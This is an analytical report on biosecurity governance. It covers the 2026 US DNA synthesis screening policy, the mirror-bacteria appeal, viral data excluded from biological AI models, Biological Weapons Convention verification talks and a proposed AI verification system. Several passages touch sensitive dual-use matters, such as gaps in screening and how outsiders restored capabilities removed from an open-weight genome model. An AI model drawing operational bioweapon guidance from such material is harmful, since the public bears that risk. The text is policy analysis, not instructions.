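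The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a workable system with too narrow a scope. Laboratories with federal life science funding must buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- check every order of 50 letters or more with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified;
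- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will test the software and the suppliers rather than rely on the suppliers' assurances. The industry consortium had no such testing. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order. A new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

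The European Union may soon have a broader law, while Britain still relies on advice. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the three approaches:

| | Position in November 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued; full force in October 2027 | Laboratories with federal life science funding, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of funding, up to five years without grants, possible fraud claims |
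| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None |

An international technical standard has also existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that countries do not have to adopt it.

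The American policy's biggest weakness is that it does not bind private buyers, who account for an estimated quarter of the country's research on human pathogens. A supplier with only private customers can skip screening. Two bills in Congress would help close this gap. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever is paying, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

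Specialists gave the November policy a cautious welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reporting by *Science* in which the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Esvelt thought that the policy would make misuse harder but that the 50-letter threshold left a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back.

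Foreign suppliers are another problem. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It has no national screening rules, although some of its large companies belong to the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, and that foreign suppliers will screen orders to keep those customers. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This estimate seems too hopeful for a policy limited to federal grants, since a supplier could screen only its grant-funded customers, but it is more plausible for a law that covers every buyer.

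In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biologists and security experts in an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping in the United States. GEN published the letter. The AI companies' support is useful, but the screening would place little burden on them because DNA suppliers would do it.

### The call not to build mirror bacteria

DNA screening is meant to stop particular customers, but in December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody make mirror organisms. Their appeal, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* alongside a long technical report.

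Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right glove. Life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for instance, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, and the signatories thought it would take another 10 to 30 years.

The signatories worried that a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in the bodies of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that normally limit bacteria might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread largely unchecked through soil and water. The signatories could not test this without making a mirror bacterium, so they argued from what biologists know about immunity and ecology.

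Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell but stopped in 2023, according to Common Dreams. Endy and Esvelt also signed, as did Thomas Inglesby, who had estimated the accident risk of flu research ten years earlier, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who helped develop the Tianjin guidelines.

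The signatories asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for work with that goal. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Unlike the pause that led to the Asilomar meeting, the mirror-life appeal has no end date and mostly concerns work that nobody can do yet. That made it easy to sign, and for years it will be hard to tell whether people are keeping to it. Adamala's decision is better evidence of commitment than the other signatures because she gave up a project of her own.

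The appeal was also meant to start a wider discussion. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a page on Astrobiology.com, lists meetings planned in Britain and Singapore, among other places, to examine the findings and discuss what to do. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, though its advice does not bind governments or funders.

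The main disagreement since then has been over where to stop short of a living cell. Some chemists want to build a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could produce mirror-image drugs in quantity. It would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. If funders ban only the finished organism, scientists could complete most of the work before any rule applied, but banning the ribosome as well may block useful medicines to prevent an organism that is still decades away. The objection that a ban is premature is therefore weak for the whole organism, which has few obvious uses that its parts don't have, and much stronger for the ribosome.

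The Convention would already cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one made out of curiosity. The scientists who signed the call against mirror bacteria wanted nobody to make one, whatever the purpose. Even if the Convention had inspectors, they could not have enforced such a ban under its terms.

### Viral data left out of biological AI models

A biological AI model learns from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. It can predict what a mutation will do or propose a new sequence. Some developers have tried to keep their models from learning about dangerous viruses, which is another way of deciding in advance not to do certain work.

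In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and certain toxins from the training data for the public version of ESM3, its model for designing proteins. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the data for Evo 2, a model of whole genomes that it released in 2025. Both did so voluntarily, although the omissions make the models less useful to scientists working on, for example, a flu vaccine.

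Evo 2's developers reported that the released model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, at times little better than guessing. But a model can still learn from the viruses its developers leave in. The Hindustan Times article describes an August 2026 study in which scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Those viruses could help treat infections, and they show how much a model can learn about viruses in general without data on human viruses.

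It is less clear how long the protection lasts. Anyone can download Evo 2 and alter it, and the institute cannot take it back. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues found that outsiders could restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out of an openly released model therefore probably makes casual misuse harder but protects much less against a skilled team. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that only about 3% of some 370 biological models had safeguards of any kind.

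One response is to control the data as well. In *Science* in February 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, another signatory of the mirror-life appeal, proposed sorting biological data into five levels of risk. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new results that link changes in a virus to how easily it spreads or how badly it harms people. Approved researchers could study these on secure computers but not take copies away. Medical researchers already face similar restrictions when using patients' genetic records.

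Such managed access resembles the DNA supplier's customer check, and a single database that does not take part would weaken it in the same way. It also cannot restrict the many viral genomes that are already public. It could still keep the most informative future results away from people trying to restore a model's missing abilities, if laboratories in several countries adopt the same levels. The restrictions would do the most harm in an outbreak, when scientists who have never worked together need one another's data within days, so the committees that approve access would have to work much faster than the American panels that review experiments.

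Some scientists who design proteins with AI have also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The promise is part of a set of commitments published in March 2024, which more than 170 of them eventually signed. It brings business to suppliers that screen, partly offsetting the orders they lose to cheaper rivals. As with the consortium's own rules, nobody checks whether the signatories keep it.

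## The return of verification talks, 2022 to December 2026

In December 2022 the Convention's members agreed to discuss verification again, 21 years after the United States ended the talks on an inspection protocol. In the meantime they had relied on two older arrangements: a yearly exchange of reports and the Convention's articles on consultation and complaints.

### What members report each year

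Members agreed on the reports, known as confidence-building measures, at the 1986 Review Conference. They promised to tell one another about their highest-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and to encourage their scientists to publish and meet foreign colleagues. In 1991 they added defence research, vaccine factories, relevant national laws, and any offensive or defensive programme they had run since 1946. The reports are due each April.

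Many members don't send one. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, the Convention's secretariat counted 113 reports in its 2025 annual report, which means about 60% of members sent one. Only governments could read 74 of these, so only about one member in five made its report public.

Most of the missing reports probably have a mundane explanation, such as a small ministry with nobody to fill in the forms. But even a complete set of reports would do little to show whether members were complying. The Soviet Union sent reports in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was still developing weapons, and the United States left its secret defence projects out of its reports. A member that doubts a report can ask questions under Article V, but the member being questioned decides how much to answer.

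### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

For years before 2022, a Pentagon programme paid to equip and secure public health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine, some of which kept dangerous pathogens. In March 2022, shortly after invading the country, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of developing biological weapons in these laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme there.

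Russia then used the Convention's procedures in order, first calling a formal meeting of the members under Article V. It was only the second such meeting in the treaty's history. The first, in 1997, had considered Cuba's charge about crop-eating insects without settling it. The members met in Geneva in late August and early September 2022. Russia put its questions and the United States and Ukraine answered them, but the members reached no consensus on the outcome.

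In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate and report by the end of November. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so it would have failed even if nobody had held a veto.

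Russia's evidence was weak. Its documents showed that the United States had paid for work on dangerous pathogens in Ukraine, which neither Washington nor Kyiv denied, but the Convention bans such work only if its purpose is hostile. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes the charges as part of a years-long Russian disinformation campaign.

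Even so, the procedure did little for the accused. The proposed commission would have included both Russia and the United States, and no neutral body had the authority to visit the laboratories and report what it found. In 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley had warned that a rival could use inspections to spread false accusations. Russia spread them without any inspections, and a credible inspectorate might have helped the United States answer them. Russia has continued to pursue the charge since the vote, and in August 2026, CBW Events reported, it was still pressing members to consider its proposal that they report on their overseas military laboratories.

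### The group that has to agree on everything

The United States had softened its tone a year before the talks resumed. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, Sullivan (2021) urged delegations to drop "old all-or-nothing mindsets" and explore new transparency and compliance measures.

The Review Conference of 2022 set up the Working Group and gave it seven subjects, including verification, confidence-building and the Convention's finances. The group's mandate, reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), was to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The group can only recommend measures, which a Review Conference or a special conference has to adopt. It works by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block its report.

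Members gave the group fifteen days of talks a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025. When the December 2025 session closed, delegations had agreed on only about half of the draft, CBW Events reported. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which lasted one day instead of three.

The 2022 conference also asked the group to design two permanent bodies:

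- **A science body** would follow developments in biology and advise members on them. Its experts would serve as individuals and declare their conflicts of interest. Under text agreed in August 2026, members would get a report every year, and each Review Conference would get a compilation covering five years.
- **A cooperation body** would help members carry out Article X, the promise to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology. A small steering group would run it, and a trust fund would pay for projects.

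Neither body would inspect anything. The science body could still be useful, because members have no common source of advice on whether a new technique matters to the treaty. Mirror bacteria are a good example. UNODA listed an August briefing for delegates whose planned topics included whether such a body could monitor the subject.

The cooperation body matters most to poorer members. Members have found it hard to agree on the trust fund. The United States objected to taking money from non-members such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

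### More talks on verification, but no measures

The draft of October 2025 contained no inspections, compulsory declarations or new powers to investigate. On verification, it recommended that members set up another working group, open to all of them, to develop such measures. The new group would consider:

- checks on site and from a distance;
- compulsory declarations, and how they would fit with the existing yearly reports;
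- quick investigations of alleged violations;
- whether the Convention needs its own organisation;
- how to protect military and commercial secrets.

Negotiators had written provisions for nearly all of this by 2001. The new group would also work by consensus and report to the Review Conference after next, expected in 2032. Unless members called a special conference sooner, verification measures could not take effect until more than thirty years after the protocol collapsed.

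The delay is easier to defend if members use the time to find out what works. The draft encouraged them to hold trial visits with industry and send the results to the new group. Biotechnology has changed a lot since the trials of the 1990s, so negotiators would learn more from new trials than from another round of statements. But the trials would be voluntary, so cooperative hosts would again be the most likely to take part.

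CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 there was a clear consensus, shared by the United States, that the next Review Conference should create the new group. The US position is a modest concession, since agreeing to discuss verification does not commit a country to accepting it.

### What the governments disagree about

One dispute is over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations object to "possible", arguing that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others answer that voluntary measures could supplement a binding core, and that the new group should be free to consider both. In August the United States also raised questions about "legally-binding". Fluegel writes that for decades American officials have met calls for a binding agreement with "tepid and ambiguous statements", while Russia and Iran have long called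 for one.

The yearly reports are good evidence for making measures legally binding. Members promised to send them but have no legal duty to, and two in five don't. A legal duty wouldn't give a small ministry more staff, but it would make failing to report harder to excuse. The best argument for voluntary measures is that they could start sooner, because a new treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and some would take years to do so. That argument would be stronger if the draft offered any voluntary checks that could begin soon.

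Members also disagree about what the new group should verify. In February the United States proposed limiting it to Articles I and II, the ban on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Several delegations wanted verification to cover "all provisions", including the duty to share technology under Article X. Excluding Article X makes some sense, since inspectors looking for weapons shouldn't also have to judge whether rich countries share enough technology. But the American proposal is too narrow. It also leaves out Article III, so a state could help another country build weapons without breaking either article under review.

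India wanted any verification arrangement to apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". It has long complained that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty discriminates by letting five countries keep their weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention makes no such exception, but a system based on declared sites could still send most visits to countries with large industries.

Iran's main demands are about trade. It and several other members object to export refusals and sanctions, which they call unilateral coercive measures. According to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations, the August talks on this subject divided the United States, Australia, France, Germany and Italy from Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China. Delegations often argued over a single verb. The United States wanted to say that an advisory group "may" report on cooperation, while Iran wanted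 "will". Germany supported the United States, and France preferred to leave the question open.

Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. A week before the August talks, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the Convention. European governments have mostly sought compromises. A Dutch diplomat led the small-group talks on verification, and in February, after consulting the others, he concluded that the chair's original wording was the best basis for further work.

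### The August session of 2026

The group's ninth session ran from 17 to 21 August. Its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, tracked progress by colour-coding the draft, with green for text that delegations had agreed in formal meetings and yellow for text they had agreed only in informal ones. By the last day, green and yellow text together made up 93.5% of the draft.

Less has been settled than the figure suggests. When Meyer tried on the first morning to turn the yellow passages green, delegations began to object to wording they had already accepted informally. He closed the meeting early and told them to go home and consider whether they wanted "to be serious". Even green text is provisional, because no member is committed to any part until all members accept the whole.

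Meyer had also set aside the most difficult subjects so that talks on the rest could progress. They include trade restrictions, on which delegations later agreed some of the text, and whether the new bodies must decide by consensus. Russia returned to the consensus question in the last hours of the session, when it asked to keep a paragraph about the science body in brackets. If the science body needs every member's consent to act, it will struggle to give independent advice on the subjects where members most need it.

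On the last day, the Dutch facilitator proposed new wording on what the verification group might discuss, which drew on the prohibitions in Article I. Delegations accepted almost all of it. They also agreed on the whole section about confidence-building measures, which Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider.

Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, was leaving Geneva that day. He was hopeful about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Members would then be back where they had been in 2021, he said, because nobody would repeat the work of the past four years.

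Bencini had reason to press the delegates, and he said he hoped the warning would make them more flexible, but he was probably right about the two new bodies, which have taken years to design and are close to agreement. Members have less to lose on verification, where a failure in December would lose them a promise of further talks. The larger risk is that governments stop trying. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), doubts that many would pay for another four years of meetings.

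Guthrie also heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to another forum, and he suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice. The Protocol has no article on sharing technology, so its members could discuss investigations without bargaining over exports. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so a stronger Protocol would not cover a secret programme like Biopreparat.

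The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The members' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, will set the dates of the Review Conference due in 2027.

### The promise of an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised most specialists because the United States had rejected the protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant". NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed it and cited its own use of machine learning against the spread of nuclear weapons.

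Officials have specified very little since. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that no plan or working paper followed. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke about it at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), presented AI as a possible aid to "implementation, verification, and enforcement".

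DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect and trace outbreaks, and screen DNA orders. These are sensible uses, but most would help a government that already wants to comply. He mentioned verification measures at the end of his speech, without connecting them to AI. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event, on "near-term, practical applications" of AI in carrying out the treaty. Longer-term uses would have to wait for more mature models and better data.

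Georgetown Security Studies Review, which is outside the government, gives the clearest account of how such a system might work. It proposes software that would combine the yearly reports with public laws, budgets, purchases, patents, scientific papers and health data. The software would look for sudden changes, for example when a prolific laboratory stops publishing or a country starts buying much more equipment for work with dangerous pathogens. A human analyst would examine each lead, and a government could then ask about it under Article V.

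Import records can help reveal a biological weapons program. In Iraq, they gave inspectors their best lead. Software might have found that lead sooner, but inspectors still had to enter Iraqi sites to check it.

The system could miss a violator in several ways:

- **Missing data.** A secretive government publishes little, and software can't find a change in records it doesn't have. If the system used only public reports, it would have nothing from the 74 governments that restricted theirs or from those that sent none.
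- **A good cover story.** Biopreparat did real civilian research. A similar organisation today could keep publishing on vaccines and buying equipment at a steady rate.
- **False data.** A government that knew what the software looked for could feed it invented papers or purchase records.
- **Few examples to learn from.** Few countries are known to have had organised weapons programmes, mostly before laboratories kept digital records. Developers would have little to train or test a system on.

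Open countries would attract suspicion because they publish so much. A university laboratory may stop publishing because its grant ended, its director retired or a company bought the rights to its results. Even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent laboratories, as inspectors would. Inspectors can go back and check again, but the software's users would have to ask the suspected government for more information.

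Georgetown Security Studies Review tries to limit the damage by treating each result as a lead rather than a verdict. The accused government would see the reasoning and have time to reply in writing. These safeguards are fair, but they would not create a system that "everyone can trust". Russia and China are unlikely to accept suspicions generated by American software, and the United States is unlikely to accept suspicions generated by Russian or Chinese software. Members would have to agree on who runs the system, which data it may use and who can check how it works. A one-year voluntary trial, which the Review also proposes, would be a cheap way to find out whether the leads are useful.

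The more basic limit is access. Satellite images and intercepted messages could not settle how the victims at Sverdlovsk had caught anthrax, but fieldwork in the city did. Better analysis can help governments decide where to look, but they still need an agreement that lets people investigate on site.

Fluegel accepts that AI won't close the verification gap and thinks specialists have paid too much attention to the technical details. In his view, the speech mattered as a political signal from a country that had long resisted strengthening the treaty. He advised diplomats to keep Trump's interest by offering him a chance to export American AI, starting with tools that help poorer members with their reports and research. The advice was reasonable in December 2025, and Washington has kept promoting such tools. But its negotiators have been more cautious. In February they sought to narrow what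 the new group could verify, and in August they questioned the words "legally-binding".

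## Whether the treaty changed how biologists work

By 2026, biologists had worked for half a century under a ban on biological weapons that nobody verifies. In that time they had adopted containment rules, codes of conduct, reviews of dangerous experiments and checks on DNA orders, and some had agreed not to build mirror bacteria. The record suggests that most of these norms had a cause other than the Convention or its lack of inspectors.

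### What prompted each norm

| Norm | What prompted it | Does its founding document cite the Convention? | Would it probably exist without the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rules | Gene-splicing experiments of the early 1970s | No (Asilomar statement, 1975) | Almost certainly |
| Codes of conduct | The anthrax letters and the end of the protocol talks, both in 2001 | Yes (academies' statement, 2005) | Probably, but later and with less official backing |
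| Review of experiments | The anthrax letters, the mousepox and poliovirus papers, then bird flu | Not confirmed for the Fink report (2003); the American policy of 2026 does not name it | Very probably |
| DNA screening | The anthrax letters, a reporter's order of smallpox DNA, fear of clumsy laws | Not confirmed | Very probably |
| Mirror-life appeal | Biologists' own analysis of what such an organism could do | Not confirmed | Almost certainly |

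The last column is a judgement based mostly on the events in the second column. Citations are weaker evidence, because authors often mention a treaty only as background, and a treaty can influence authors who never mention it. If the documents marked "not confirmed" turned out to cite the Convention, the judgements on those norms would change little.

Containment is the easiest case. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, mentions neither weapons nor the Convention. Some of the experiments it proposed deferring would also have interested a weapons inspector, including cloning toxin genes, cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than 10 litres of altered bacteria that could make harmful products. Like these restrictions, Article I of the Convention depends on the type and quantity of an agent. The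 resemblance is coincidental, and it would be wrong to infer the treaty's influence from it, because a large tank of dangerous bacteria is a hazard whether it leaks or someone empties it on purpose.

A British government working party on the genetic manipulation of microbes also reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar and before the Convention came into force.

Codes of conduct have the closest tie to the treaty. Its members devoted a year of meetings to them, and the academies included a version of Article I in their statement. Even without the treaty, some academies would probably have written codes after the anthrax letters, since investigators soon suspected a scientist, but it seems less likely that 69 of them would have endorsed a single text.

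The treaty had less influence on the review of experiments and the screening of DNA orders, because a government that belonged to no weapons treaty would have worried just as much about anthrax sent through the post.

The mirror-life appeal owes the Convention even less, because it asks biologists to give up work that the treaty permits.

Israel never signed the Convention, so it offers a rough check on whether the treaty changed how biologists work. Its institutions still need approval for research on listed disease agents, under a law prompted by worry about terrorism, and its academy endorsed the 2005 statement on codes of conduct. Israeli biologists therefore work under some of the same norms as biologists in member states. The comparison is imperfect, because they publish in the same journals as everyone else and could have picked up the treaty's influence indirectly. But it counts against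 the claim that the treaty changed everyday laboratory work.

### What criminal law took from the treaty

The evidence that the treaty changed practice is stronger in criminal law. Making the banned activities a crime is the obvious way for a member to meet its duty under Article IV. The US Patriot Act of 2001 does this in words very close to those of Article I, which makes the treaty's influence unusually easy to trace.

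However, Congress passed that law because of terrorism, and might have written a different test if it could not have borrowed one from Article I. The law also makes little difference to a biologist with a documented vaccine project, since it mainly affects people who keep large stocks of anthrax and cannot explain why.

Laws passed since 2004 are harder to attribute to Article IV, because a parliament could have passed them to comply with Security Council resolution 1540 instead. Only the parliament's debates or the text of the law could show which one it was following.

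### Scientists who appealed to the treaty

A few prominent biologists turned to the Convention about eight weeks after it came into force. On 22 May 1975, Baltimore (1975) wrote to Fred Iklé at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on behalf of the American organisers of Asilomar, saying that the potential for new agents of biological warfare was "inherent" in recombinant DNA technology. He wrote that the conference had not discussed the question because the organisers were more concerned about public health. That was slightly unfair to Richard Novick's working party, which had put the danger in writing, and to Baltimore himself, who had mentioned it in his opening remarks.

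Baltimore quoted Article I, which seemed to him to ban using the technique for weapons. He wanted to know whether the American government agreed, and whether other signatories might have reason to read the article differently.

His letter is good evidence that the treaty gave scientists a standard to appeal to. It also shows that three months after Asilomar, the organisers were still asking whether diplomats had dealt with biological weapons. This weakens the generous theory that they could leave weapons off the meeting's agenda because they knew diplomats had done so.

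In December 1975 Matthew Meselson described the Convention for the New York Academy of Sciences as a treaty about the uses of "our rapidly growing knowledge" of life. In March 1976 he sent Baltimore's correspondence with the agency to a consultant on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He wrote that the Convention "certainly" prohibited military use of recombinant DNA, but that an explicit official statement on the record would be helpful.

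Joshua Lederberg had also taken this for granted until he read an article by two Soviet writers, in 1977 or soon after. He then claimed, in *Soviet Interpretations of Recombinant DNA*, to have found a loophole. Article I covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins", and a country might argue that a piece of synthetic DNA was neither, even if someone had modelled it on a virus and meant to use it as a weapon.

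The loophole looks smaller than he feared, because the treaty's phrase "other biological agents" is broad and DNA that makes a cell produce a virus does what a biological agent does. But he noticed early on that a dangerous sequence could matter as much as a dangerous microbe, and DNA suppliers now try to deal with that problem when customers place orders.

These three men were not typical biologists. Baltimore had just helped run the most famous meeting in molecular biology, and Meselson and Lederberg had advised governments on biological weapons for years. When Rappert and Dando asked ordinary biologists about the Convention three decades later, few knew about it. So the treaty gave a small, well-connected group a standard they could at least cite when dealing with officials. It could affect other biologists only through laws and employers' rules.

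### Why so few states have these weapons

The claim that the ban made weapons work shameful depends partly on what governments did, because biologists cannot join a weapons programme that does not exist. No state now openly claims to have a biological arsenal. Cross and Carus find that only the United States and Egypt ever acknowledged such a capability while they had it. In April 2025 the American government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and that Iran still intended to research and develop biological weapons. It also had concerns about Chinese activities. Even if all four countries had programmes, the total would be well below the ten of the late 1970s.

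The treaty may deserve some credit for the decline, but the timing makes this hard to establish. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection commissioned by NTI, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 18 probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had one or probably did. Most of those 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the Convention. Joining may have confirmed a decision they had already made, or some may have disarmed so that they could join. The order of events doesn't show which.

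Cross and Carus think biological weapons are rare mainly because they are of little use in war. France, Britain and the United States gave them up and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Cross and Carus also argue that even if the norm against biological weapons has weakened in recent years, the number of programmes has not risen in response, so the norm cannot be the main restraint.

That last argument is shaky because it depends on counting secret programmes, and the same two authors stress how often intelligence agencies have miscounted them. A programme that began in 2022 might not come to light for years. They also conclude that the norms are still intact. If so, there has been no real test of what happens when the norms fail.

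A deeper problem with setting usefulness against the ban is that the ban makes the weapons less useful. As Cross and Carus point out, a weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and a government can hardly announce a biological arsenal when nearly every state has promised not to have one. It also can't train troops openly or display the weapon. The treaty therefore causes some of the low utility that they offer as an alternative explanation. It can't cause most of it, because Nixon's advisers already thought the weapons poor in 1969, when the United States could legally possess them.

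The ban has the least effect on programmes meant to stay secret, because a service that intends to deny everything loses little by being unable to announce its weapons. Cross and Carus report that most programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and were for assassinations.

#### The skill needed to make them

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, offers another explanation in the same collection. She argues that living agents are fragile and unpredictable, so each stage of making a weapon takes hands-on experience, which a government cannot buy along with the equipment.

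Iraq had ample money and foreign equipment for its programme, which she dates from 1974 to 1996. It owned fermenters but could not scale up production until a fermentation specialist joined in the late 1980s. It had machines for drying the agents, which makes them easier to spread, but nobody who knew how to use them on the agents. Staff from the chemical weapons programme loaded liquid agents into chemical bombs that burst on impact, and the explosion would have destroyed most of the contents. UNSCOM was right to look for the missing tonnes of growth medium, but Iraq's arsenal was much less capable than that quantity suggested.

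The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to make biological weapons from 1990 to 1995 failed at every stage, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She blames the failures of both Aum and Iraq on a lack of expertise and on leaders who interfered in technical decisions. Having to work in secret also hindered both programs.

Secrecy connects her explanation to the ban. A weapons scientist who cannot advertise a job, publish a method or ask a colleague at a conference why a culture died will learn slowly and teach few others. The Convention gave governments another reason to hide such work, so it probably helped to keep the skill scarce. How much it helped is unclear, because the American programme was secretive even while it was legal, and Aum would have hidden its work from the police whatever treaties Japan had signed.

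Her explanation is persuasive about the programmes that failed, but less useful for explaining why most governments never tried to make the weapons, unless they knew how hard it would be. It also doesn't explain why biologists wrote codes of conduct or reviewed experiments. If anything, people who thought the weapons were nearly impossible to make would have seen less need for either.

#### Revulsion that came before the treaty

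Michelle Bentley, another contributor to the collection, thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the taboo. People find these weapons repulsive, and she wants governments to "recognize, formalize, and codify" that feeling. Cross and Carus disagree with her about how much the taboo explains. Even if she is right, the treaty may not have created the taboo, because governments can only codify a feeling that people already have.

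Three decades before the Convention, Hitler forbade Germany to develop biological weapons. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, he did not change his mind even when he was losing the war and his scientists warned him that the Allies were working on them. The SS defied his orders and pursued them. Hitler's reasons may have had nothing to do with morality, but the case shows that a government could reject these weapons without a treaty that banned them.

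Evidence about scientists would most help the claim that the treaty brought biological weapons work into disrepute, because scientists so often started the programmes. Cross and Carus name Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain, Ishii Shiro in Japan and several others as decisive advocates. If the ban had made biologists ashamed to propose such work, it could have stopped a programme before military leaders heard of it. But Yuri Ovchinnikov was pressing the Soviet leadership to expand its programme while diplomats were writing the treaty, and Wouter Basson promoted South Africa's programme after the treaty was in force. A scientist who had the idea but kept quiet out of shame would have left no record, so this part of the claim may be true but impossible to confirm.

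### Chemists had inspectors and wrote guidelines anyway

Chemistry provides the best available test of the claim that biologists took on responsibility because there were no inspectors. Chemistry already had OPCW inspectors when chemists wrote The Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015, so ethical codes do not arise only where inspection is missing.

An inspectorate has good reason to want a code of conduct, because a code costs it very little and can at least reach people its inspections don't. Its staff visit factories and weapons sites, but not every university laboratory where a student might make something toxic. They also have no say over what a lecturer teaches or whether a chemist accepts a job abroad.

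Chemists wrote codes even though they had inspectors, so a lack of inspectors is not necessary for codes. The lack may still have made biologists write codes sooner or take them more seriously, and the dates fit this looser claim. The academies had a statement for biologists within four years of the protocol's collapse, while chemists waited until their inspectors had been working for nearly twenty years. But biologists had also just lived through the anthrax letters, which would explain the timing equally well.

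The two fields are also not independent. Chemists wrote The Hague guidelines ten years after the academies issued theirs for biologists, and many countries send officials to both treaties' meetings. If chemists partly copied biologists' codes, and those codes arose partly because the biological treaty had no inspectors, then that gap contributed to a code under the chemical treaty. Finding out would require the drafting records of The Hague guidelines.

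The comparison also cannot show the effect of a ban, because both treaties ban a whole class of weapons. Isolating that effect would require a field with similar dangers and no ban. Nuclear physics comes closest, since the non-proliferation treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. But its dangerous materials are much easier to count and guard than biology's, which could explain any difference in the scientists' habits.

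### Separating the ban from the gap

Much of the confusion about the Convention's influence comes from mixing up two hypothetical cases, one with no treaty and one in which the treaty has inspectors. The table above covers only the first case, which removes both the ban and the meetings where governments discussed codes of conduct. Judging the effect of the missing verification requires asking what biologists would have done if the 2001 protocol had succeeded.

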